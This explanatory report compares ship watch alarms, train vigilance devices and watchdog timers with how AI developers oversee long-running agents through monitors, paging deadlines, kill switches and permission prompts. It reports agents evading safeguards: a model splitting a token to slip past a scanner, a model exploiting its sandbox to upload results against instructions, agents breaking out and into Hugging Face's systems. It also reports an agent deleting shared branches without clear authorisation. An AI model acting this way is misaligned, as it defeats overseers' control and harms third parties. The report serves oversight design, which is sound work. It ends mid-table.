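# Supervising autonomous AI agents with timed human acknowledgements, and how habituation weakens them

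## What is supervision by timed acknowledgement?

In supervision by timed acknowledgement, a person overseeing a machine must respond to a signal within a set time. If the person does not respond, the system calls someone else or acts on its own, often by stopping the machine. Ships and trains have long used this method. AI developers now apply parts of it to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or a browser.

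Suppose a company has an AI agent move customer records from an old database to a new one overnight. The job takes about eight hours, and the agent has permission to copy, alter and delete the records. One engineer is on duty. Every 30 minutes, a panel on her screen lights up, a chime sounds, and she has two minutes to press a button. If she does not, the system telephones a colleague. If the colleague does not answer within ten minutes, the system suspends the agent until morning.

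Nearly every version of this scheme has the same parts. A timer counts down and restarts at each press. The dormant period is the time between a reset and the next demand, during which the scheme collects no information about the engineer. The light and the chime are the signal, and the press is the response, or timed acknowledgement. Escalation passes an unanswered or serious alarm to another person, here the colleague. The default action is what the system does if nobody answers, which can be to continue, pause or stop. This company chose to pause. If it had chosen to continue, the button would do little more than record who was awake. Even with the pause, an engineer who falls asleep just after a press leaves the agent running for up to 42 minutes: 30 in the dormant period, two waiting for her and ten waiting for the colleague.

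### Presence checks, alert acknowledgements and permission prompts

The engineer may press several buttons during the night, and the buttons can look much the same on a screen. How much evidence a press provides depends on what prompted it.

The half-hourly button is a presence check, which tests only whether she is there and responsive. The light and chime carry no information about the agent. The chime sounds when the timer runs out, whether the agent is working perfectly or has spent the last twenty minutes deleting the wrong records. Her press shows that somebody responded within two minutes.

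An alert acknowledgement begins when a monitoring program detects an event, such as an agent trying to open a file outside its assigned folder. An engineer sees a description of the event and presses "acknowledge" to take charge of it. Her colleagues can then see that she is handling it, but not whether she has understood or fixed the problem. Some organisations therefore require more than an acknowledgement. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams when a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. Acknowledging the alert is not enough, because the teams are expected to pause the activity even if they are unsure whether the breach is real.

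A permission prompt is a request to approve or refuse one action that an agent proposes. The engineer sees the command itself, such as one to drop a table from the old database, and decides before it runs. Of the three responses, hers comes closest to a judgement about what the agent is doing. Her approval shows only that she authorised that one command, and she may have clicked without reading it. A prompt also needs no timer because the agent can wait for her answer, so the default action is a pause.

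A reviewer who approves single steps can also miss where they are heading. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never received the whole string. Each step could look acceptable to a reviewer who approved them one by one.

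### Dead man's controls and watchdogs

Timed acknowledgement comes from the dead man's control, which lets a machine run only while a person keeps acting on it. Every walk-behind lawn mower sold in the United States since 1982 has one. The user holds a lever against the handle, and the law requires the blades to stop within three seconds of release. The machine stops without anyone having to notice a danger or decide anything.

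However, the control responds to pressure from any source. For convenience, some boat owners attach the engine's safety cord to the boat instead of to themselves, so the engine keeps running when they fall overboard. A train driver who collapses can hold a pedal down with his body weight. Railways therefore added a timed demand that the driver release the pedal and press it again, which is harder to do by accident than holding it down.

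The forum post *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* proposes a mechanical timer that would cut the electricity supply to a cluster of AI chips unless a human operator reset it. One reader objected that a hostile system would escape if it copied itself to hardware without such a switch. The post concedes that a powerful superintelligence could get around any switch people built, and recommends the device for the less capable systems that would come before one.

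With a watchdog timer, the machine, rather than the person, has to show that it is still running. A computer restarts a countdown at regular intervals, typically between ten milliseconds and about a minute. If the program hangs, the countdown runs out, and the watchdog restarts the computer or forces it into a safe state with motors and heaters off. Some watchdogs have two stages, rather like the engineer and her colleague. After the first countdown expires, the computer can still save a record of its condition, and after the second, it restarts. A heartbeat applies the same idea between machines. One machine regularly signals that it is working normally, and another treats a missing signal as a sign of failure.

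A watchdog can be defeated much as a weight defeats the pedal. A small program that only restarts the countdown will keep doing so after the useful work next to it has stopped. Careful engineers restart the countdown only after checking, for example, that enough memory is free or that a file that should be changing has changed.

Spacecraft carry a command-loss timer that resets with each command from Earth. People supply the sign of life, as with a dead man's control, but when the timer expires, the software treats this as a failure of the radio receiver and may switch to a spare. Voyager 2 recovered from a receiver failure in this way. A designer therefore has to decide whether to treat silence as evidence about a person or about a piece of equipment.

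The overnight company could install both kinds of device, and the agent could still copy every record into the wrong table while the engineer pressed her button on time all night and the server never missed a heartbeat. A timed press is evidence about whether a person is attentive, which is separate from whether the system is in the state it should be in. Evidence about the system has to come from state verification, which means checking what the system is doing and whether it is within its limits without relying on the operator's response.

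A presence check is easily confused with oversight. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* describes a switch that fires unless someone "checks in and verifies that all is well", but resetting a timer shows only that someone has checked in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene when risks require it. A presence check involves neither monitoring nor intervening, and shows at best that someone is available who could do both. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

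### How attention weakens

A press can lose its value over time, even as evidence about the person. Researchers distinguish several ways this happens, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus through repetition rather than through tired senses or muscles. On the engineer's first night, the chime makes her look up and read the agent's log. A month later, she hears the chime just as well but presses the button while looking at something else. She no longer reads the log, which was the useful part of her response.

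In alarm fatigue, people who face many alarms, most of which need no action, respond more slowly, less well or not at all. For example, a nurse on a ward where loose sensors set off the monitors all day may take longer to reach the bed when a monitor sounds because a patient is in danger. Such a delay comes from the proportion of alarms that need no action as well as the total number of alarms.

Approval fatigue is the same decline in people who answer many permission prompts. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of such prompts, and it suggests that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't establish this, since most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval. Anthropic also reports that when the agent presents a whole plan, users reject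 it 39% of the time. This may be because people read plans but skim prompts, or because plans contain more to disagree with.

Vigilance decrement is the worsening of detection over a long watch, and it can occur without any alarms. A radar operator might pick out faint echoes early in a shift and miss equally faint ones an hour later. The overnight engineer would face this problem if her employer removed the button and told her to read the log continuously instead.

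Automation complacency means checking less because the machine is usually right. After forty nights without a mistake, the engineer stops comparing the number of records in the old database with the number in the new one. But checking less can also be sensible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The increase could reflect complacency, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and its stop. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruption counts do not measure how many problems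 went unnoticed.

### Why long-running agents raise the question

An agent can act faster than a person can read and run for longer than a person can watch. If the overnight agent issues one command every five seconds, it issues 360 between two presses of the button and 5,760 in eight hours. An engineer who spent ten seconds on each command would need sixteen hours to review the night's work. These figures are illustrative, and real agents often wait for a program to finish. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) claims, in discussing academic papers, that AI produces text faster than people can read it, but provides no measurements.

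There are better data on how long agents work. In early 2026 most agent work was still brief, and Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds. But the longest turns were growing. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. By July OpenAI was describing models whose actions may take place over hours, days or even weeks. According to Anthropic, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has finished code ready for review by morning.

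A long run gives an agent time to do things it could not do in a short one. In one internal test, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on had a different instruction, to submit results to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model followed that one. Restrictions on its test environment should have blocked the upload, but the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in them and then uploaded the results. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked. In that hour, the engineer could have answered two of her half-hourly checks without learning anything about it.

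Supervising each step more closely is an alternative, but it becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that its customers had built and found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks and 67% of those in complex ones. However, the company could not see every safeguard its customers had in place.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes how a continuously operating agent acts between human observations, so the decisions behind a fault may be long past, and unobserved, by the time somebody notices it. Foster therefore treats human attention as a scarce resource that oversight has to allocate. Each interruption uses some of it, while each decision left to the agent risks an error that nobody can undo. A button that the engineer must press every 30 minutes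 takes up attention at the same rate all night, whether the agent is reading a file or deleting a database.

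## How do ships and trains require a timed response?

Merchant ships carry an alarm that works much like the overnight engineer's button. At night, one officer may be alone on the bridge while the autopilot steers, and if that officer falls asleep or collapses, the rest of the crew may not notice. The officer must show that they are awake every few minutes, or the alarm wakes other people. Train drivers must also respond to prompts, often less than a minute apart, but if a driver does not respond, the train brakes.

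### The ship's watch alarm

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets the rules for the ship's alarm. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002), or resolution MSC.128(75), covers systems installed since July 2003. The alarm is meant to detect when the officer of the watch, who is in charge on the bridge, can no longer do the job.

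After each reset, the system stays dormant for 3 to 12 minutes, as set by the captain, or Master. A light on the bridge then starts to flash. If the officer does not respond within 15 seconds, an alarm also sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds without a response, a second alarm sounds in the quarters of the backup officer, the Master or both. If nobody resets the system in the next 90 seconds, a third alarm calls other crew members who could take action. Larger ships may extend this last delay to up to 3 minutes, which gives the Master or backup officer time to reach the bridge before the third alarm sounds.

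| Event if nobody resets the system | Time since last reset, 3-minute dormant period | Time since last reset, 12-minute dormant period |
|---|---|---|
| Light flashes on the bridge | 3 min | 12 min |
| First alarm, on the bridge | 3 min 15 s | 12 min 15 s |
| Second alarm, for the backup officer or Master | 3 min 30 s | 12 min 30 s |
| Third alarm, for further crew | 5 min | 14 min |
| Third alarm with the longest permitted delay | 6 min 30 s | 15 min 30 s |

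With the longest dormant period, a second person gets the first call 12 minutes and 30 seconds after the officer collapses in the worst case, when the collapse comes straight after a reset. A ship making 15 knots covers just over three nautical miles in that time. If the collapse is equally likely at any moment in the dormant period, the average wait for the call is six and a half minutes. A Master who chooses a 3-minute dormant period cuts the average wait to two minutes, but the officer then gets up to 20 flashes an hour instead of five.

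Ships that do not carry passengers may skip the third alarm and sound the second everywhere at once. This may bring help sooner, but each false alarm wakes more people.

IMO also requires the signals to become harder to ignore as the sequence goes on. The officer can dim the flashing light to protect night vision but cannot turn it off. The first alarm should alert the officer without startling them. Later alarms must be loud enough to wake sleeping people.

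### What counts as a reset

IMO rarely gives the reason for a reset rule, but most of the rules prevent an obvious shortcut. The crew can reset the system or silence an alarm only from parts of the bridge that give a proper lookout. An officer therefore cannot keep pressing a button in a back room, and a Master woken by the second alarm cannot switch it off from bed. Whoever responds must be somewhere with a view of the sea ahead, but they can still respond without looking.

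Holding a button down neither extends the dormant period nor suppresses the alarms, so an officer can't tape it down and forget about it. Pressing early gains little, because each press starts one full period from that moment. After ten presses in a row, the dormant period is still 12 minutes.

The equipment must be tamper-proof, and only the Master can change the dormant period or switch modes, including to "off". So a tired officer cannot lengthen the dormant period from 3 minutes to 12 or turn the system off.

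Besides a button press, IMO accepts a reset signal from other bridge equipment that can register the officer's "physical activity and mental alertness". The Isle of Man Ship Registry's *Bridge Navigation Watch Alarm Systems (BNWAS)* (2018) allows passive infrared detectors, which sense the movement of a warm body, because they register physical activity. An officer who paces the bridge may go all night without seeing the light flash. This spares the officer interruptions, but movement is weaker evidence of alertness than a button press, because a person can move about without paying attention to the ship.

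The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) turns IMO's rules into requirements and tests for manufacturers in a standard called IEC 62616. The draft of its second edition, *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), counts an officer as mentally alert if they carry out "consciously intended operations" or make movements that the ship's own motion did not cause. The second criterion is broad, since it could include minor movements such as scratching an ear.

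An officer who is awake but needs help can press the emergency call button to sound the second alarm, followed by the third, without waiting for the dormant period to run out. IMO makes this button optional. The IEC draft adds that only a manual reset can cancel an emergency call. If a motion sensor could do so, the officer would cancel the call by moving around.

### Automatic mode and the 2026 draft

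The 2002 resolution also includes an automatic mode, which switches the alarm on when the crew engages the autopilot and off when they disengage it. But the Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, requires the alarm to run whenever the ship is under way at sea, so a crew that relied on automatic mode would break the treaty whenever they steered by hand.

In May 2014 the IMO therefore issued a circular, MSC.1/Circ.1474, advising ships not to use automatic mode until it revised the resolution. In *Navigation*, a notice published the following month, Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency called the mode "superfluous" and inconsistent with the treaty. It also reported that SOLAS would require the alarm on ships built before July 2002, in stages between 2016 and 2018. The Isle of Man Ship Registry now expects the alarm on every commercial ship over 150 gross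 tonnage, including yachts, except for certain high-speed craft.

The circular was an interim measure, but twelve years later the IEC draft still reproduces the text of the 2002 resolution, including the automatic mode. To address the contradiction, the draft requires the user manual to include an instruction that crews on SOLAS ships not use the mode. The alarm timings stay the same, and equipment must offer dormant periods of at least 3, 6 and 12 minutes. The draft reduces the time the backup battery must last from six hours to half an hour.

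The draft also renames the sounds from "alarms" to "audible indications", because they summon an inactive officer and do not belong on the bridge's list of active alerts about equipment or navigation. This distinction is similar to the one between a presence check and an alert acknowledgement.

The IEC circulated the draft on 3 April 2026 for a vote that closed on 26 June. The German version, DIN's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), was open to public comment until 30 September. Publication is forecast for October 2027, and the 2010 edition remains the published standard until then.

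### Dead man's handles and pedals

A dead man's handle or pedal brakes the train when the driver releases it. The US rule for passenger trains, which Chan Robles reproduces, requires braking whenever the driver fails to "maintain proper contact" with such a control. The control has no dormant period, so it stops the train sooner than a timer would if the driver slumps away from the pedal.

Holding a pedal down for a whole shift is hard on the body. *Driver-Centred Safety Device*, from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, describes a survey of 950 Southern Railway drivers in which the pedal was a main concern. Drivers complained that it sat off-centre at an awkward angle and took too much force to press. Southern then tested different pedal positions and forces with 20 drivers to design a better one.

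Holding down a pedal can be too strenuous for drivers on long-haul freight trains. *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2024) contains a confidential report about one type of locomotive. The person who made the report said these locomotives lack the pedals and handles used on suburban trains because drivers would have had to hold one position for up to 12 hours.

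Railways can require drivers both to keep pressure on a control and to respond to a timer. ARTC's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005), for track in New South Wales, lists one system with a dead man's handle or pedal and another that adds a vigilance device. Niki Mok describes Britain's existing driver safety device as either a dead man's switch or a button that the driver must acknowledge, with a delay of one minute.

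### Vigilance devices

A vigilance device, which Americans call an alerter, measures the time since the train driver last did something. *49 CFR 229*, part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, defines it as a device that detects changes in the driver's use of the controls. If there are none within a set time, lights and sounds prompt the driver to move a control or press a reset button. If the driver does neither, the brakes stop the train.

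Ordinary driving can therefore keep the device quiet. The US rule for locomotives outside passenger service lists six actions that restart the timer, including moving the throttle, working the brakes and sounding the horn (reproduced in FindLaw, 2025). At least three of these automatic resets must always be working. Before a train leaves its first terminal, the crew must also test the device by letting the timer run out until the brakes come on, which checks the default action as well as the button.

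The same rule ties the interval to speed:

interval in seconds = 2400 ÷ speed in miles per hour

The formula gives an interval of 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph, which keeps the distance between demands constant. A train travelling at *v* miles per hour covers *v*/3600 miles each second, so in 2400/*v* seconds it covers 2400/3600 miles, or two-thirds of a mile. The interval may be off by up to 10 seconds, which at 60 mph can add a sixth of a mile. Below 20 mph the formula would give long intervals, such as four minutes at 10 mph, so the rule instead sets the interval at between 110 and 130 seconds.

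As of April 2025, the European Union (2025) requires a moving train to brake, after a warning, when the driver has taken no action for a set time of between 5 and 60 seconds. Only a workshop can adjust this time, and the railway must justify its choice. The train must also brake if the driver keeps up the same action beyond a set limit, which can be at most 60 seconds. This closes the same loophole as IMO's rule about holding down a button, so a driver's body resting on the pedal can't hold off the brakes indefinitely.

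*Vigilance Systems and Timing Cycles* (2025), a code of practice from RISSB, the rail industry's standards board for Australia and New Zealand, mentions 30 to 60 seconds between prompts as typical. It leaves operators to set their own intervals based on the risks on their routes. It also warns that a train can travel a significant distance between prompts while the driver is not alert, and that drivers may respond out of habit.

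These figures are not directly comparable because they cover different periods. The European time includes the warning and runs until the brakes come on, while the American interval ends when the alarm sounds, before braking begins.

Some railways vary the interval so that drivers cannot predict it. The Australian standard AS 7511 gives the example of a random wait of 25 to 45 seconds between the last reset and the first warning. The operator in the ATSB case had switched its locomotives to random intervals of up to 65 seconds, arguing that random intervals stop drivers from responding by muscle memory.

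The complainant thought the change might create more risk than it removed. On long hauls drivers seldom touch the controls that reset the timer, so the prompts could come as often as every 25 seconds. Each time, the driver had to look away from the track to tell the vigilance light from other flashing messages, and could miss a signal or a person on the line. According to the report, intervals on locomotives should not fall below 60 seconds, which is longer than any interval in the AS 7511 example. Neither side supplied measurements. The regulator said it would raise the matter with the operator, and ATSB pointed out that the standard's figures are only guidance.

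### The British Automatic Warning System

The British Automatic Warning System is linked to the signals along the line, so a driver who has to respond also learns something about what lies ahead. A train approaching a signal passes over a magnet on the track. If the signal is clear, a bell sounds in the cab and the driver doesn't have to do anything. If the signal is at caution or danger, a horn sounds and the driver must press a button to cancel the warning. Pressing the button also displays a yellow and black disc, known as the sunflower, to remind the driver of the warning.

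According to *Automatic Warning System (AWS)*, a guide to British signalling, the system fully applies a train's brakes if the driver does not respond to a warning within about two seconds. Braking starts at the caution signal, so the train can stop before the stop signal beyond it. The Great Western Railway introduced the system's main forerunner in 1906.

In the report's terms, cancelling the horn is an alert acknowledgement. But the horn sounds the same for a yellow signal, which tells the driver to be ready to stop, as for a red one. Pressing the button shows that the driver heard a warning, but not that the driver knows which signal caused it. It also leaves the braking to the driver, so the system will brake for a driver who has passed out but not for one who presses the button without looking. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2008) found that a driver in a case from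 Didcot had cancelled two warnings in quick succession without checking the signal ahead.

British railways cover part of this gap with the Train Protection and Warning System, which does not depend on a response from the driver. According to RAIB's report on a train hauled by the steam locomotive Tangmere, the system brakes a train that passes a red signal fitted with the equipment, or approaches one too fast. It acts on the signal and the train's speed, so a driver cannot satisfy it by pressing a button. The system combines state verification with a default action, although it checks only two facts about the train.

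European rules include another kind of alert acknowledgement, for freight trains with derailment detectors. When a detector finds that a wagon has derailed or may be about to, it sets off lights and alarms in the cab. The driver has 10 seconds, plus or minus one, to acknowledge them before the brakes come on. Here the driver can override the braking, which might matter in a tunnel or on a bridge.

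### Summoning people or braking

The devices differ most in what happens when nobody responds.

| Device | Trigger | Time allowed | Person called | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's watch alarm | 3 to 12 min since last reset | 30 s before the call to a second person | Backup officer or Master, then further crew | Ship continues; alarms summon people |
| Dead man's handle or pedal | Loss of pressure | Set by the railway | None | Brakes |
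| US locomotive alerter | 2400 ÷ mph seconds without a reset; 110 to 130 s below 20 mph | On newer locomotives, a light at least 5 s before the alarm; braking follows | None | Brakes |
| European driver activity control | No action, or one unchanging action | 5 to 60 s without action, including the warning; at most 60 s for one action | None required; signal available to the train radio | Brakes |
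| British Automatic Warning System | Signal at caution or danger, or certain speed restrictions | About 2 s | Signaller, by the driver, after the train stops | Brakes |
| European derailment alarm | Derailment, or signs of one | 9 to 11 s | None | Brakes, unless the driver overrides them |

The ship's alarm does not control the engines or the rudder. IMO lists only lights and alarms as outputs, so if nobody comes, the ship keeps going. IMO does not explain this choice, but differences between ships and trains make it reasonable. A ship usually has other qualified officers a few minutes from the bridge, whereas a train may have only one driver. A train can also stop on its track while signals hold back the traffic behind it. A large ship takes a long time to stop and becomes hard to steer as it slows.

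Stopping a train has dangers too. RAIB's *Stainforth Road* (2018) describes a freight train that its vigilance device had stopped across a level crossing near Doncaster. The barriers were up and the warning lights were off, and a car ran into the last wagon. Gordons LLP's *RAIB releases publication on collision between two passenger trains* (2026), a law firm's summary of an investigators' notice, describes a much worse collision. A faulty Automatic Warning System had stopped one passenger train, and a second passed two yellow signals and a red before hitting it at about 49 mph. The collision killed one of the drivers and injured 162 people.

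## Which AI agents are supervised this way now?

No AI developer appears to supervise an agent the way the watch alarm supervises a ship's officer, by regularly demanding a response and calling a second person if none comes. Developers have instead adopted separate parts of this scheme. OpenAI pages its staff and gives them a deadline, and it has built browsing agents that pause when the user stops watching. Coding agents ask for permission and wait, although automated checks are replacing many of those requests.

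### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The closest match is OpenAI's rules for its own staff. In July 2026, agents that the company was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, describes how the company now handles such behaviour. Automated monitors examine what agents do and any of their reasoning that is available. The monitors are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff day and night, and whoever responds can end the experiment.

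The paged teams then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. The first limit is for how soon the monitoring system should alert people to a problem, and the second is for how long they may leave it unresolved. The second limit might have changed the outcome in June, when on-call staff investigated an early alert and advised against stopping the test.

The monitoring covers a growing share of OpenAI's work. In August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required it for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It monitored Astra, a newer model with stronger hacking abilities, whenever that model used tools for any purpose. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power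 as the monitored models themselves used. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools.

How long an agent can misbehave before anyone pauses it also depends on how often monitors check it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that in its most advanced training runs and its internal coding work, OpenAI checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. Because a turn can be long, the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

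Suppose it reaches that target, and an agent does something dangerous just after a check. The agent could run for another 90 minutes: 30 until the next check, 30 more until the notification, and 30 more until the pause. That is enough time for 1,080 commands at the overnight agent's pace of one every five seconds.

OpenAI's one published timing from a real incident is much shorter. In September a model reached the live internet during training. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The team could therefore investigate while the training run was still going. A single case that OpenAI chose to publish is weak evidence of how fast staff usually respond, especially at night.

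### What happens if the paged staff do not respond

Under OpenAI's August rules, people had to pause an agent themselves, so it could keep running if the page woke nobody. The company knew of this gap, and its incident report mentioned work on software that would end an evaluation if paged staff did not respond "within a short period of time". This would add a default action that doesn't depend on anyone being awake, like train brakes that come on even if the driver is unconscious.

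OpenAI was also working on a second kind of automatic stop. In September, The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems* reported that the company had told two members of Congress about this work in a letter. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* reported that monitors would eventually shut down activity automatically when they detected a serious enough problem. Such a stop would depend on what the agent had done, whether or not anyone had answered a page. The AI Kill Switch Act, then pending in the House of Representatives, would require developers of particularly powerful systems to keep the technical ability to suspend them.

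In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping agents, which it describes in *Control Room*. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how the system works. Control Room gives every research job that runs agents an identification number. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model, and the software checks whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends an order to Control Room, which then refuses all the job's later requests.

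The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to avoid overloading Control Room with requests. If Control Room itself fails, every job loses access to its model. This works like a dead man's control, except that the jobs depend on a working authorisation service rather than a driver's foot.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a stopped job loses its model, but its other programs may keep running. For example, if the overnight agent had already started a script to delete old records, the script might still finish. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room, or figures on how often it has stopped a job and how many of those stops followed false alarms.

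OpenAI can therefore now stop a research job without anyone pressing a button. It is unclear whether an unanswered page triggers such a stop, as OpenAI planned in August. Accounts of Control Room describe stops triggered by a researcher or a monitor, and they mention no countdown that begins when staff are paged. The 35 seconds start only after the decision to stop the job, so if a team spends its full half-hour investigating, the agent could run for more than 30 minutes after the page.

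### Pausing first and asking afterwards

For people who use its agents, OpenAI has the agent stop first and a person then decide whether it may continue. By mid-July 2026 it was already doing this with the long-running internal model that had uploaded its results to GitHub. The new monitor could pause a session and alert the user, who could resume it after judging the alarm false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and later adjusted it to interrupt users less often.

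OpenAI planned a similar arrangement for the release of Astra. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), people using ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may have to review an action before a paused task continues. This needs no deadline, because the task stays paused while the user is away. The drawback is lost time, and OpenAI warned that the monitor might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

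Companies that build products on OpenAI's models reach them through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. *Misalignment monitoring*, an OpenAI guide for developers, says that when a task is flagged, it stops, the customer's program receives an error, and there is no general way to resume the conversation. The guide advises the customer to send no further actions, keep the records, and show the available information to the user or whoever is responsible for the task. That person should compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

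The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance, so a harmful step may already be complete when the monitor detects it. For some types of request, OpenAI sends an alert but does not stop the agent.

An organisation can also have these alerts sent to a central system, so that someone other than the user learns of the problem. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* says this works for ChatGPT, Codex and the API. These alerts could start an escalation chain, but the customer has to build the rest, including whom to call, how long to wait and what to do if nobody replies.

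The first message contains only an identification number. The customer's server acknowledges it, possibly hours before a person reads the alert, and then fetches the details. These include a general category of concern and references to the affected requests, but may not include a reason. They also show whether OpenAI registered a block on the conversation. According to the guide, this does not confirm that the agent has stopped, so the customer has to check the state of the task separately.

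### Watch mode in browsing agents

Watch mode is more like a presence check. OpenAI introduced it in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that could use a web browser for tasks such as filling in forms and ordering goods. On especially sensitive sites, such as email services, Operator required the user's active supervision. It paused automatically if the user became inactive or left the page, according to its system card, the safety document OpenAI published with it.

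OpenAI kept the idea in later products. ChatGPT agent, which succeeded Operator in July 2025, required active oversight for some critical tasks, such as sending emails. The company's Atlas browser, released that October, paused on some sites, such as bank websites, to make sure the user was watching.

Watch mode has a trigger and a default action but no backup person to call. If the user switches to another tab while the agent is in their email account, the agent waits. A backup is less necessary than on a ship because one user usually starts and follows a browsing task, and waiting a few minutes does little harm.

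Watch mode detects when the user is inactive or leaves the page, but this doesn't show whether the agent is writing to the right person or attaching the right file. Someone could keep the page open and occasionally move the mouse while watching television, much as a ship's officer could keep a motion sensor from triggering an alarm by pacing the bridge. One advantage of watch mode over a button that sounds every half-hour is that it applies only where a mistake could be serious. A user who asks the agent to compare train times and then send an email has to supervise the email but not the search.

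### Permission prompts and auto mode

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, unless the user chose otherwise. These permission prompts have no timer or escalation, and if nobody answers, the agent waits. That is safe but awkward for long tasks. If the overnight agent asked for permission at one in the morning while the engineer was asleep, it would do nothing more until she woke up.

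Users could reduce the interruptions by approving a whole category of commands in advance, or by confining the agent to a restricted environment where it could do little damage. They could also turn off all prompts, and Anthropic reports that they did so at the start of a quarter of interactive sessions.

In auto mode, an AI model called a classifier makes most of these decisions about whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of checking. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, need no review. Edits inside the project folder also need no review, since the user can inspect them later through version history. The classifier reviews everything else, including most commands and any changes to files outside the folder.

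A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The classifier checks whether the user authorised the action, which is stricter than checking whether the action would help with the task. For example, one user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a software project). Claude began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The classifier should block an action like this because the request was vague and the deletion could not be undone.

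When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and either looks for a safer approach on its own or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and returns to manual approval. If a program is running Claude Code without an interface, the process ends instead, because there is nobody to ask.

The limit of 20 blocks could end a long task even if the agent did nothing wrong. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, an agent would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 actions. The overnight agent issues 5,760 commands in eight hours, so it would reach the limit after nearly seven. With no interface, the process would then end, about an hour before the job was finished. This assumes that the classifier reviews every command and that its error rate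 stays the same. Three false blocks in a row would be very unlikely if the errors were independent, so reaching that limit is better evidence of a real problem.

Under manual approval, most prompts are for routine commands. In auto mode, a prompt that follows three consecutive blocks suggests that the agent has repeatedly tried actions that the classifier flags as unsafe. The user has more reason to read this prompt, but may have to catch up on hours of work they were not following.

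On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, unless users had already chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. At first, large organisations and customers using Claude through the API or a cloud provider had to turn auto mode on themselves. Administrators can disable it.

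Anthropic justified the change partly with a study in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Other developers are also moving away from constant prompts, and OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

### Confirmation in Amazon Bedrock Agents

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for companies that build their own agents, offers two forms of human confirmation. With "user confirmation", the agent asks for a yes or no before it calls a particular function, such as one that books a day off for an employee. With "return of control", the agent passes the proposed call to the company's own application, which can let a person change the details before the application carries it out. The employee could then correct a wrong date instead of rejecting the whole request.

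An employee has to look at a date to correct it, but can click "yes" without looking. The two forms differ little, however, if the application shows the details with a single "continue" button. Both are permission prompts because they ask about a particular action. The company would have to add its own timer and its own rule for calling a second person.

### The missing presence check

The table shows which parts of the scheme each system has. For watch mode, it describes the design that OpenAI published for Operator.

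| System | Trigger | Time limit | Escalation | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paging rules | Severe alert from a monitor | 30 min to rule out a false alarm | Safety, security and research teams | Staff pause the activity |
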